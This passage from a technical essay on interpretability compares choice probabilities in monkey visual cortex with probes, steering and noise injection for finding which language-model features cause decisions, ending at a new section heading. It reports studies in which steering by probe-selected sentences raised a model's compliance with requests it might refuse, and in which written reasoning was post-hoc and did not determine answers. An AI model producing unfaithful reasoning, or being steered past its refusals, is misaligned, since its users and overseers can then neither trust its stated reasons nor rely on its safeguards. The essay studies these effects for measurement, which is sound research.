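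They then applied the method to two monkeys performing a task with a real "far from zero" rule. A monkey saw a tilted grating and judged whether its angle came from a narrow distribution (standard deviation 3°) or a wide one (15°), both centred on the same angle. The best strategy is to answer "wide" if the grating is tilted more than about 5.5° from that centre in either direction, which is right 82% of the time. The monkeys were right 74% and 76% of the time.

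Electrodes recorded activity at 95 sites in the primary visual cortex (V1). Squares and products of this activity covaried with the monkeys' choices within each category. Statistics that were more informative about the category also tended to have higher choice correlations, as expected if the readout is optimal. The correlation between predicted and measured choice correlations was 0.65 in one monkey and 0.83 in the other for squares, and 0.53 and 0.72 for products.

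This shows that nonlinear statistics can reveal a relation that single activations would largely miss, but it doesn't show that the monkeys used these particular cells. The tilt of the grating still varied within each category and influenced both the cells and the choice. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the data so that different cells' responses came from gratings with different tilts, the correlations between predicted and measured values fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. They found no significant relation between choice and the cells' internal noise at a given tilt. They cite another analysis of the same data that detected an influence of internal noise on choice, but it required a trained nonlinear model of the whole recorded population.

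The method also requires the researcher to test statistics that can reproduce, in some weighted sum, the rule the brain or model uses. Testing squares of features would detect the rule about unusual loan amounts but not the one about matching regions, which requires products of features. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million products of pairs, and rules involving three features would require far more. Yang and colleagues expect their test to be of little use for complex tasks such as recognising objects, where the relevant statistics are too complicated to list.

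Researchers can partly avoid this problem when studying an AI model. The model's final step usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so earlier layers must already have converted any nonlinear rule into features that are linearly related to the logits. For the unusual-amount rule, a feature in a late layer might directly track distance from the typical amount. An ordinary choice correlation would detect that feature, and the researcher could then look for the earlier activations that determine it. A CP of 0.5 for a feature in an early layer is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it than the same result in a late layer.

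### Output temperature

When a language model draws its answer at random, temperature controls how strongly the logits determine the draw. With a logit difference of L and a temperature of T, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + exp(−L/T)).

Adding noise to L and choosing A whenever the total is above zero gives the same probabilities, provided the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale T. This distribution is symmetric, has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, and has variance π²T²/3, or about 3.3 × T². Sampling therefore acts like noise added to the decision variable after the features have had their effect.

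If the logit difference has a standard deviation of σ across trials, a feature's correlation with the noisy decision variable is its original choice correlation multiplied by

σ / √(σ² + π²T²/3).

For σ = 1 and T = 1, this is 0.48. CP is affected slightly less, because logistic noise is more concentrated near zero than Gaussian noise with the same variance. When the answers split evenly, CP's distance from 0.5 shrinks to about 0.52 times its noise-free value. A feature with a choice correlation of 0.1 would then have a CP of about 0.523 instead of 0.545, and detecting it at three standard errors would take about 5,500 trials instead of 1,500.

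The loss depends on how T compares with σ, the spread of the logit difference. If σ is 3 and T is 1, the correlation keeps 86% of its value. If σ is 0.1, as it might be when rounding is the only source of variation, it keeps less than 6%. To avoid the loss, the researcher can have the model always pick the option with the higher logit. If only a log of sampled answers is available, the researcher needs an estimate of σ to correct for T.

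High temperature doesn't always make answers noisy. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, and its responses still followed a step function. At that temperature, the logit difference would have to be about 7.8 for a single random draw to produce the less likely answer only 2% of the time. The model may also have settled on an answer while reasoning, leaving little randomness in the final draw. In that case, a correction based only on the final token would be misleading, because the randomness entered earlier, in the reasoning text.

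### Reading the decision variable directly

For one-token answers, researchers can avoid most of these problems by recording the logit difference, because they then don't need to infer the threshold or correct for the choice rate or the temperature. If a model's developer reveals only token probabilities, researchers can calculate the logit difference by multiplying the temperature by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Using the logit difference solves the problems caused by sorting runs into two groups, but not those caused by nonlinear rules, since a feature can determine the logit difference and still have no linear correlation with it.

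The researcher must also assume that the model makes its decision at the chosen token. Wasson and colleagues, who read moral choices from the probabilities of the first output token, acknowledge that treating these probabilities as a model's preference is an assumption. The models produced this token before any written reasoning, and other studies have found that models can reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate. The logit difference at the first token may therefore favor a different answer from the one the model would give after writing out its reasoning.

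Refusals are harder still because no single token marks them. A model can refuse with "I can't", "Sorry" or a lecture on safety, and "I" can also begin a helpful answer. The model may also start to comply and then stop. The difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" measures how the reply is likely to open, which is at best a proxy for whether the model will help. Actions that take many steps have the same problem. If an agent deletes a file after 50 steps, the deletion may depend on many small choices, none of which had a logit difference between "delete" and "don't delete".

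Researchers can still calculate a CP in such cases by classifying each complete run as a refusal or not, but they can't safely convert it into a readout weight. Estimating the choice rate for each prompt is more informative. Researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt, generate many continuations from that point, and count how many end in refusal. They can then use the log odds of refusal as the decision variable. With 100 continuations per prompt, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. At that sample size, 1,000 prompts would require 100,000 continuations. The result relates the activations to the model's tendency to refuse when it starts writing. It can't show which features matter later, when the model's own output has become part of its input.

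## Telling causes of a decision from its consequences

Suppose the postcode activation in the loan classifier has a choice correlation of 0.8. The activation may influence the decision, it may result from a decision the network has already made, or something else may influence both. The table gives a simple model of each case. The feature x and the decision variable d each have a variance of 1, and e, s, u and v are independent sources of variation.

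| Relation | Equations | Choice correlation | CP | Change in d if an experimenter raises x by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drives decision | d = 0.8x + 0.6e | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Feature follows decision | x = 0.8d + 0.6e | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shared cause | x = 0.89s + 0.45u; d = 0.89s + 0.45v | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0 |

If all the variables are normally distributed, x and d have the same joint distribution in all three cases, so no number of trials can tell the cases apart. Readout weights don't help either if x is the only recorded feature, because its weight is 0.8 in every case. When x and d share a cause, recording s as well corrects the error. When x is a consequence of the decision, the error remains unless the other recorded features explain d completely, because x carries information about whatever they leave out.

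Timing can help, since activity that begins after a decision can't have caused it. Neuroscientists have therefore looked closely at when choice signals appear.

### Late choice signals in the visual cortex

In *Dissociation of Choice Formation and Choice-Correlated Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Goris, Ziemba and colleagues (2017) recorded cells in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex. Two monkeys watched a striped pattern for half a second and judged which way it was tilted from a boundary. Both did the task well, and both had cells sensitive to small changes in tilt. Yet the average CP was about 0.5 in one monkey, and 0.46 in V1 and 0.44 in V2 in the other. On average, when a cell in the second monkey fired more, the monkey was less likely to choose the tilt the cell preferred.

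These cells' fluctuations may have been a result of the monkey's choice. If they had driven it, the monkey would seem to have been acting against its best evidence. The timing also suggests that the choice came first. The cells distinguished between tilts as soon as they responded, but their activity was unrelated to the choice until about 250 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. The relation then grew stronger until the pattern disappeared. It also appeared in V2 before V1, although visual signals normally reach V1 first. Goris and colleagues suggest that the monkey had already decided, and then either suppressed the cells that had favoured its choice or turned its attention to the other tilt.

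The negative sign alone wouldn't establish this, because shared noise can also push a CP below 0.5, as it did in simulations by Gu and colleagues. The late start and the reversed order of the two areas are better evidence. However, the monkeys had to wait for the pattern to disappear before responding, so nobody knows when they decided, and the effect appeared in only one animal.

### Feedforward and feedback effects in the same cells

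Choice probability (CP) can stay steady while its cause changes. In *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015) simulated a sensory circuit and a decision circuit with connections in both directions. When they removed the feedback connections, CP rose quickly and then decayed, because later sensory fluctuations had less influence once the decision circuit settled on an answer. When they kept the feedback but removed correlated noise from the sensory input, CP rose slowly and levelled off, following the growth of the decision. With both feedback and correlated noise, the two effects roughly added up, so CP rose quickly and stayed level, as it does in recordings from area MT.

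Wimmer and colleagues then looked for both contributions in the original MT recordings. Britten and colleagues had found that replaying identical dots did not reduce CP, but that comparison didn't separate the early and late parts of the trial. In the first second, the average CP was 0.512 with identical dots and 0.532 with dots that varied between trials (p = 0.02, one-tailed). In the next second, the averages were 0.533 and 0.529, which did not differ significantly. Chance differences in the stimulus seem to have contributed to early CPs, while late CPs seem to have had another source.

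Feedback is a plausible source, and individual cells' CPs also became more stable late in the trial, as expected if a decision signal grows slowly. But the difference between the early CPs is small, and the recordings don't show feedback directly. Even with feedback, a cell's activity can still affect the choice. An emerging decision can raise a sensory cell's activity, which then strengthens the decision, so the activity is both a consequence and a cause of it.

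### Choice signals in other combinations of cells

If feedback simply boosted the cells that favour the chosen answer, the choice signal would appear in the same combination of cells as the evidence. Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, tested this by recording groups of MT cells. They fitted one decoder to predict the direction of motion and another to predict the monkey's choice when the stimulus was identical. The cells' weights in the two decoders were only weakly correlated (r = 0.146). Cells that were more sensitive to direction had larger weights in the direction decoder (r = 0.651) but not in the choice decoder (r = 0.039).

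These correlations probably understate the true overlap. Identical stimuli made up only 5–10% of the trials in a session, so the choice weights must have been noisy, which lowers the correlations. The 583 recorded units came from 71 sessions, or about eight per session, so the decoders also lacked data from nearly all the cells in the area.

The time course is stronger evidence that the choice signal wasn't driving the decision. Each stimulus contained seven pulses of motion, and Levi and colleagues changed whether the strong pulses tended to come early or late. The two monkeys learned to rely on the period with the stronger pulses, but the choice signal always peaked after the pulses they relied on most. It also continued after the motion ended, when the CP of the decoded population activity exceeded 0.7. Even a large CP measured with a fixed stimulus can therefore come mostly from activity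 that follows the decision.

### A single pass through a transformer

In a transformer, the researcher knows the order of computation exactly. During one forward pass, each layer takes its input from earlier layers, so nothing in layer 30 can affect layer 10. If the loan classifier answers with one token, a feature in layer 10 can't be a consequence of the logit difference computed at the end. The two could still covary because they share a cause, such as affluent wording.

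A feature can also be a consequence of a decision that the network makes partway through its computation. Suppose the network decides in layer 10 whether to approve the loan, and a feature in layer 20 uses the result to help determine the tone of the reply. The layer-20 feature would predict approval almost perfectly, but removing it would not change the decision. The researcher can rule this out only by finding out which features later layers use.

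### Repeated answers to one prompt

Feedback occurs again when a model writes more than one token, because each sampled token becomes part of the input to every layer at the next step. Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a request that it sometimes refuses, and reasons in text before it decides. While it processes the prompt, its activations are identical in every run apart from rounding, so every feature has a CP of 0.5, as in the example where the loan classifier drew its answer at random.

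The runs separate at the first token that differs, and that token may itself predict the decision. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small DeepSeek model. The model complied in 70% of continuations when its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could be chance. Suppose, though, that it is real and that half of the 100 runs begin each way. The model then complies in 35 of the "Okay" runs and 20 of the "Alright" runs. A feature that only detects the word "Okay" would be active in 64% of the runs that comply and 33% of those that refuse. Its CP would be 0.65, higher than that of the average MT cell, even though the feature might have no effect on the answer.

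Now consider only runs with exactly the same text up to some point. At that point their activations are again identical, so every CP returns to 0.5. The answers still differ, because the model draws different tokens later. In general,

activation at token t = f(prompt, text up to token t),

where f is the fixed computation of the network. Once we know the prompt and the text so far, the activation gives no further information about which answer a particular run will reach.

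An activation can predict how often a model will make a given choice after a particular piece of text. If one opening leads to compliance 70% of the time and another 40%, a probe may be able to distinguish them. Anyone claiming that an activation "predicts the answer" therefore needs to specify what varied between trials. If the trials used different questions, the activation may have tracked the question; if they were repeated answers to one question, it may have tracked the words already written, including any that state the answer.

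### Predicting answers before the reasoning starts

Several recent studies have trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activations at the end of the prompt. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this for five Gemma and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. The probes' area under the ROC curve was above 0.98 for every model on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging whether behaviour was acceptable. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most.

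The calculation is the same as for CP, but each trial was a different question. One question is about a soldier at Iwo Jima who speaks into his iPhone. A feature that detects the anachronism will predict the answer even if the model doesn't use it, just as mixing applicants gave the unused postcode a CP of 0.75.

To test whether the probe direction affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations as the model wrote its response. This changed more answers than adding random directions of the same size. The written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer, and one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But they steered every token after the prompt, including those that gave the final answer. As they acknowledge, the steering may have affected the answer tokens directly, so the result doesn't show that the activation before the reasoning determined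 the answer.

Changing the reasoning text tests this separately. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52–78% of answers changed on the anachronism task, where the early probes were almost perfect. The early activations therefore didn't determine the answer, although they predicted it well when the model wrote its own reasoning, which rarely contradicted it.

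In contrast, the early probe for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms. Even there, steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they write, but note that their steering method may not suit such models.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did find that steering affected whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, called an external tool, such as a function that changes the volume. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted this decision with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. The researchers then steered the models along the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool". At the strongest setting, this changed between 11% and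 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. In one case, a user asked for a song and the steered model, which had no way to play music, set the volume to 100. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

The control shows that the effect is specific to the direction, but it doesn't show when the direction matters. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning but added it throughout the prompt and the response. A cleaner test of early commitment would change only the activations at the end of the prompt.

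*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a model from one tool towards another changed which tool it called in 56–78% of tool pairs across eight models. Steering in the last layer could work just by raising the score of the tool's name, so the paper compared its steering directions with directions built from the output weights for those names. It concludes that the model makes part of the choice before the output layer.

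### Predicting answers during the reasoning

As the model writes, a probe can predict its answer from both the question and the text so far. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning. They compared the probes with interrupting the model to make it answer immediately, and with asking a second language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

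On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate early in the reasoning, while the second model could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the later reasoning on the easier questions therefore made little difference to the answer.

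The activations are a function of the question and the text, so the probe's lead over the second model doesn't mean that they contained evidence missing from both. The probe benefits from work the model has already done to combine the two, while Boppana and colleagues let the second model abstain so that it would not solve the question itself. The interruption test shows only that the model could give the answer at that point, not that the direction found by the probe was responsible.

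Kortukov and colleagues measured how the text changes the choice rate for six behaviours, including refusal and flattery, in four reasoning models. After each sentence of a response, they generated ten new continuations and counted how many ended in the behaviour. This takes a lot of compute, since a prompt with ten responses of 50 sentences each needs 5,000 continuations. They then trained linear probes to predict these rates from the activations. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64–91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour.

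The probes' average errors ranged from about 10 to 30 percentage points, but some of this came from sampling noise in the measured rates. With ten continuations and a true rate of 50%, even a perfect probe would differ from the measured rate by about 12 points on average. More seriously, the evaluation mixed 100 prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising requests that usually lead to refusal. The scores also included sentences from the final answer, where the behaviour may already be visible. Calculating accuracy separately for each prompt, using only sentences before the answer, would show how well the probes track changes during the reasoning.

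Kortukov and colleagues also found that probes trained only on final answers predicted behaviour poorly early in the reasoning. The gap narrowed towards the end, as the text came closer to stating a decision. A feature that detects refusal in finished text may therefore be a poor guide to the features that lead to refusal. Similarly, the choice signals in MT mostly lay outside the combination of cells that carried the evidence.

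To influence the outcome, the experimenters had the model propose several versions of each sentence and kept the one that a probe scored highest or lowest. For the small DeepSeek model, this raised the rate of compliance with requests it might refuse from 70% to 90%, or lowered it to 29%. The smallest effect was on wealth-seeking answers from gpt-oss-20b, which fell from 7.7% to 6.3%. These results show that the probe can identify sentences that change later behaviour, but not that the model uses the feature the probe reads, because each sentence also changes many other features. Selecting sentences by a feature that only detected encouraging wording could work just as well.

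### Direct tests on reasoning activations

Some studies change the activations during the reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses steering to test whether a model relies on a written step. The experimenters put an error into the step and add a steering direction meant to make the model use it. If a correct answer then becomes wrong, they infer that the model has started to follow the step. This tests whether the step influences the answer, which a probe that only decodes the answer from the step can't do.

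Other steering attempts have found little effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes steering in both directions on 198 examples to try to change whether errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer. Error rates stayed flat at every strength. An apparent rise from 5.3% to 30.3% in an early summary came from pooling types of example with very different error rates, so intervention studies can be subject to the same error as covariation studies that mix inputs. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, studied models that reason in continuous vectors instead of written tokens. Task information was still identifiable in the vectors, but steering them changed the text that followed much less than steering written reasoning did.

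An activation can also contain an answer that the model doesn't give in that run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a finding by Mehrafarin and colleagues that patching activations from a chain of reasoning can recover the correct answer even when the chain ended in a wrong one. The choice of layer matters too. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) criticises an earlier study for probing only the last layer, where the model has already mostly ranked the possible next tokens. It criticises another study for using probes without a causal test.

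To test whether a feature at one point in the reasoning affects the answer, a researcher can stop a run there, change the feature at that token only, and generate many continuations with and without the change. If the model chooses a given answer about half the time, detecting a shift of 10 percentage points at three standard errors takes about 450 continuations of each kind. A shift may come from the words the model wrote after the change, or from later layers and tokens whose computation uses the altered activation directly. To separate these effects, the researcher can supply the original reasoning after the altered token, so that any remaining shift in the logit difference between answers can't come from different words.

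## Adding known noise to internal activity

In the last section's table, the feature x has a choice correlation of 0.8 whether it drives the decision, follows it or shares a cause with it. An experimenter can distinguish the first case from the other two by adding a small random number to x on every run and correlating the decision variable with that number instead of with x. If the added numbers have a variance of 0.25, their covariance with the decision variable is 0.2 (0.25 × 0.8) when x drives the decision and zero otherwise.

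This works because the added noise comes from a random number generator. It can't depend on the wording of the input, on other features or on a decision the model has already reached, so any relationship between the noise and the output must be due either to chance or to the noise affecting the output. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* makes the same argument about random stimulation of the brain, where a correlation between the input the experimenter controls and later spikes is direct evidence that the input helps cause them. Although the analysis uses correlation, the method is an intervention, similar to a randomised trial in which every feature gets its own small dose on every run.

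Correlating the output with the whole activation, including the added noise, would bring the confounding back. In network C, the unused postcode feature has a covariance of 0.8 with the decision variable, and adding noise to the feature doesn't change this. The noise alone has zero covariance with the decision variable.

Adding noise also helps when changing the input doesn't vary a feature. If rewording an application never changes the postcode activation, ordinary covariation can't show that network B uses it, but adding noise to that activation can.

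### From covariance to slope

Let f be the decision variable as a function of the activations r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. On each run, the experimenter adds independent noise ξₖ to each feature k, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s². Then

Cov(ξₖ, f) = s² × (average of ∂f/∂rₖ over the noisy runs).

This is Stein's lemma. To derive it, hold the noise in the other features fixed and write g(ξ) for the output when the noise in feature k is ξ. The density φ of the bell curve has the slope φ′(ξ) = −ξφ(ξ)/s², so

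∫ ξ g(ξ) φ(ξ) dξ = −s² ∫ g(ξ) φ′(ξ) dξ = s² ∫ g′(ξ) φ(ξ) dξ.

The last step is integration by parts, which holds as long as g doesn't grow faster than the tails of the bell curve shrink. Averaging over the noise in the other features gives the lemma.

In network C the slopes equal the readout weights. Noise of variance 0.25 added to income, savings and postcode has covariances of 0.25, 0.125 and 0 with the decision variable, and dividing these by 0.25 gives the true weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The auditor doesn't need the noise covariance Σ or a complete list of features, and would get the right weight for postcode even without ever recording income.

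The estimates still contain sampling error. If the auditor uses one fixed wording, only the noise in income and savings makes the decision variable vary, and the standard error for postcode is √(1.25/N), or about 1.1/√N, where N is the number of runs. The size of the noise doesn't affect the standard error, because larger noise increases the signal and the background equally. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.035. If the wording also varied between runs, the standard error would be 2.5/√N and the auditor would need five times as many runs for the same precision, so working on one input at a time is better.

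Early and late features can still be told apart when noise is added at several layers. Noise in the early postcode feature and noise in the later "neighbourhood risk" feature each covary separately with the output, so both features show up as used, unlike in the regression.

A model can use a feature even when the average slope is zero. In the classifier that refuses unusually large and unusually small loans, noise in either direction makes the classifier more likely to refuse a typical loan, so the covariance is zero. The square of the noise does covary with the output, and that covariance is s⁴ times the average second derivative, which measures how the slope changes.

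### Node perturbation

Machine-learning researchers use the same identity to train networks, under the name node perturbation. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, cite versions of it from 1990 and 1993. The network processes an example once normally, with error E, and once with noise ξ added to its output units, with error E′. If the noise reduced the error, the rule adjusts the weights to move the outputs in the direction of the noise, and if the noise increased the error, it moves them the other way:

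change in weights = −(η/s²) × (E′ − E) × ξxᵀ,

where x is the input to those units and η sets the size of the step. Averaged over the noise, this equals the step that ordinary gradient descent would take. The division by s² is the same one that turned covariances into weights for network C.

Later work extends the rule to deep networks. *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) adds noise in every layer and correlates it with the change in error to estimate how each layer contributed. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) perturbs one layer at a time. *Noise-based Local Learning using Stochastic Magnetic Tunnel Junctions* (2024) describes a variant that doesn't require the noise to be known and instead compares the units' activity in two noisy runs. That may be good enough for learning, but it would mislead an auditor, because activity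 in a late layer includes noise passed on from earlier layers. An unused feature could again covary with the output by sharing that noise with a used one.

In node perturbation, the noise in all the other units makes each unit's effect on the error harder to detect. Werfel and colleagues show that in a linear network the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of units. Adding noise to all the units at once therefore scales no better than varying them one at a time.

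The same arithmetic applies to measuring features. If 10,000 features had equal weights, it would take about 90,000 noisy runs to put each estimated weight three standard errors from zero. Nudging the features one at a time would take 10,001 runs and, in a deterministic network, would involve no sampling error. Noise requires far fewer runs when few features matter. If ten of the 10,000 features had a weight of 1 and the rest had a weight of 0, 400 runs would put the estimates for those ten about six standard errors from zero, enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

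Some evidence suggests that influence is concentrated in this way. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) calculated how sensitive the outputs of four language models were to changes in every direction at a given layer. The sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of those available. But these directions changed with the context and need not line up with individual units, so a researcher who added noise to one unit at a time might find a small effect in thousands of them.

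### Comparison with gradients and ablation

For a one-token answer, gradients are usually better than adding noise. One forward and one backward pass give the exact slope of the logit difference with respect to every feature, whereas noise takes hundreds or thousands of runs to estimate the average slope nearby. Both measurements are local, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that gradients can be an unreliable approximation to the effect of a direct intervention.

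How well the local slope predicts changes in the output seems to depend on where in the model the activations are changed. Shafran and Geva pushed activations in 64 random directions at 14 strengths and showed that, at a layer 60% of the way through the model, the output change closely matched the slope's prediction. By contrast, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations after the first layer from those of one prompt towards those of another. The output barely changed within large regions but changed quickly at the boundaries between them, and these boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. The two results are compatible because such regions are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

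Suppose postcode adds 1 to the logit difference whenever its activation is above 0.5, and otherwise adds nothing. The gradient is zero on either side of this step. Ablation lowers the logit difference by 1 for any applicant above the step. The estimate from noise depends on how much noise the researcher adds and how far the applicant's activation is from the step.

| Standard deviation of noise | Average slope when activation is 1 | Average slope when activation is 2 |
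|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

For the first applicant, noise detects the step once the noise is large enough to reach it. For the second, the feature is saturated, meaning that moderate changes to it don't affect the output, so only noise too large for most purposes would reveal that the decision depends on it. Ablation can also miss a dependence. In network B, where postcode has a weight of 1, setting its activation to zero changes nothing for an applicant whose postcode activation is already zero, even though the slope is 1 for everyone.

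If the slope varies smoothly, a researcher can also average gradients over noisy runs. This estimates the same quantity as the covariance, with less sampling error. It fails for a true step like the one in the table, because every gradient is zero.

### Actions and other outputs without a gradient

Noise is most useful when the outcome has no gradient. For example, whether an agent deletes a file after 50 steps is a yes-or-no outcome, and the random choice of each token breaks the chain of derivatives. The researcher can still add noise to the features at the end of the prompt, let the agent finish and record whether it deleted the file. By Stein's lemma, the covariance between a feature's noise and the outcome equals s² times the slope of the deletion rate, which is how quickly the fraction of runs ending in deletion rises as the feature's starting value rises.

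Suppose the agent deletes the file about half the time, and raising a feature by one unit would raise that rate by 10 percentage points. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, detecting the slope at three standard errors takes about 900 runs. An experiment that raised the feature by 0.5 in half the runs and lowered it by 0.5 in the rest would need just as many runs to test that one feature, while the noisy runs test every feature at once. The result of Werfel and colleagues doesn't rule out this saving in runs, because most of the variation in the outcome here comes from token sampling, which occurs however many features receive noise. The saving shrinks if the combined noise starts to determine the outcome.

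Neuroscientists have used random stimulation to find when neural activity affects a choice. In *Perceptual Weighting of Mouse V1 Spikes Revealed by Optogenetic White Noise Stimulation*, Day-Cooney (2021) trained mice to release a lever when a small striped pattern appeared. On a third to a half of the trials, a light aimed at the primary visual cortex switched on and off at random. The light excited inhibitory neurons, which reduced the overall activity of the cells around them. Day-Cooney then averaged the light's time course over the trials in which the mouse detected the pattern.

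Across 216 sessions with ten mice, successful trials tended to have less light about 52 milliseconds after the pattern appeared. Light before the pattern, or more than 120 milliseconds after it, had no obvious effect, although the mice typically took 350 milliseconds to respond. In separate recordings, the cells were still firing well above baseline at times when light no longer had an obvious effect. The mice therefore seem to have relied on the earliest part of the cells' response. As Day-Cooney points out, choice probabilities alone couldn't have shown this. The experiment shows when this area matters, but it doesn't show which of its cells matter, because the light affected many at once.

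A researcher could do the same with a model that reasons in writing by adding fresh noise at each token and calculating the covariance between each token's noise and the final answer. Noise added after the model had settled on its answer should be unrelated to that answer. Supplying the original text would again exclude any effect the noise has by changing the words.

### How much noise to add

Noise that is tiny in each unit adds up across a layer. A layer's state in GPT-2 small has 768 units, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives the average distance between two real activations in a middle layer as about 82. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every unit moves the activation by about 8, or a tenth of that distance. A standard deviation of 3 would move it about as far as replacing it with the activation from an unrelated piece of text, but in a direction that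 no text produces. Noise that large mainly destroys information. Some experiments do this on purpose. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) corrupted part of the input with noise three times the natural standard deviation, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones repaired the answer.

Even modest noise can produce unusual combinations. In network C, adding independent noise of variance 0.25 to each feature raises the variance of the weaker pattern, in which income rises as postcode falls, from 0.2 to 0.45. The classifier therefore receives many more high incomes in poor postcodes than it normally would. These combinations also allow the noise to separate the two features, so an experimenter can't avoid them entirely.

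*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards activations from real text than to changes in random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions that each represent one concept, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions. In six language models, a mixture required a larger change than a single concept to produce the same response. Adding noise to every feature at once produces a mixture of very many directions, so it may understate the effect each feature would have if it changed alone. Sensitivity in that study also differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70, so one noise level will rarely suit every feature.

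The added noise may itself affect the model's behaviour. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tested this by perturbing the activations of sentences and asking models two-option questions about those sentences. A reaction to the mere presence of noise wouldn't create a false covariance, because positive and negative noise would trigger it equally. But the researcher would then be measuring slopes in a model that was behaving abnormally.

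How strong a feature seems also depends on which output the researcher records. The slope of a probability p with respect to the logit difference is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. If the researcher records the probability, a feature with the same effect on the logit difference in both cases will therefore seem about 25 times weaker at 99% than at 50%. Shafran and Geva observed a related limit when they steered models while keeping the text fluent. About 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the top 2.5%.

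Repeating the measurement at several noise levels is a sensible check. If the estimated slopes stay the same, the decision variable is close to linear over that range. If they rise with the noise, as in the table, there is probably a step nearby.

### Sensitivity and natural contribution

A steep slope shows that a decision would change if the feature did. It doesn't show that the feature is responsible for the differences between actual decisions, because the feature may hardly ever vary. Koulakov, Rinberg and Tsigankov, in *How to find decision makers in neural circuits?*, made this distinction for simple model networks, which are mostly linear. They define a unit's contribution to a decision as

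(variance of the unit's own noise) × (gain from the unit to the output)²,

where gain is the slope. A unit that only relays signals has no noise of its own and contributes nothing, even if its activity predicts the decision perfectly. Their comparison is with typing, where the finger muscles follow every decision about what to write and make none of them. A unit that reaches the output by two equal routes has twice the gain and four times the contribution.

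One proposal for measuring the gain in an animal is to inject a random current into one neuron at a time and record how much the animal's accuracy drops, ideally on a task it gets right about 84% of the time. A constant current could miss a neuron that affects the output through one excitatory and one inhibitory route of equal strength, because the two effects would cancel. A fluctuating current would still have an effect if the routes had different delays. Unlike a covariance, this procedure can't show which answer the neuron's activity makes more likely, because it measures how much the output varies.

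Suppose that across the wordings of one application to network C, savings has a variance of 1 as before but income varies by only 0.01. The contributions are then 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 for income and 1 × 0.5² = 0.25 for savings. Income accounts for about 4% of the variation in the decision variable, although its slope is twice that of savings. An auditor should look at savings to learn why the classifier approved some wordings and refused others, but should use the slope for income to work out what would happen to an applicant with a higher income.

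Conversely, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a direction in a Llama model that tracked the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, but steering along it across a range of 0.93 units changed the actual uncertainty by at most 0.06. The contribution of such a feature will be close to zero, however much it varies.

Koulakov and colleagues assume that each unit's noise is independent, so they can divide the variance of the output into a separate share for each unit. Features in a language model mostly inherit their variation from the input and from earlier layers, so they can vary together. If income and postcode each had a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation were 0.8, the decision variable would have a variance of 3.6. Each feature alone would account for 1, and the remaining 1.6 would come from the two varying together.

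## How covariation compares with direct intervention

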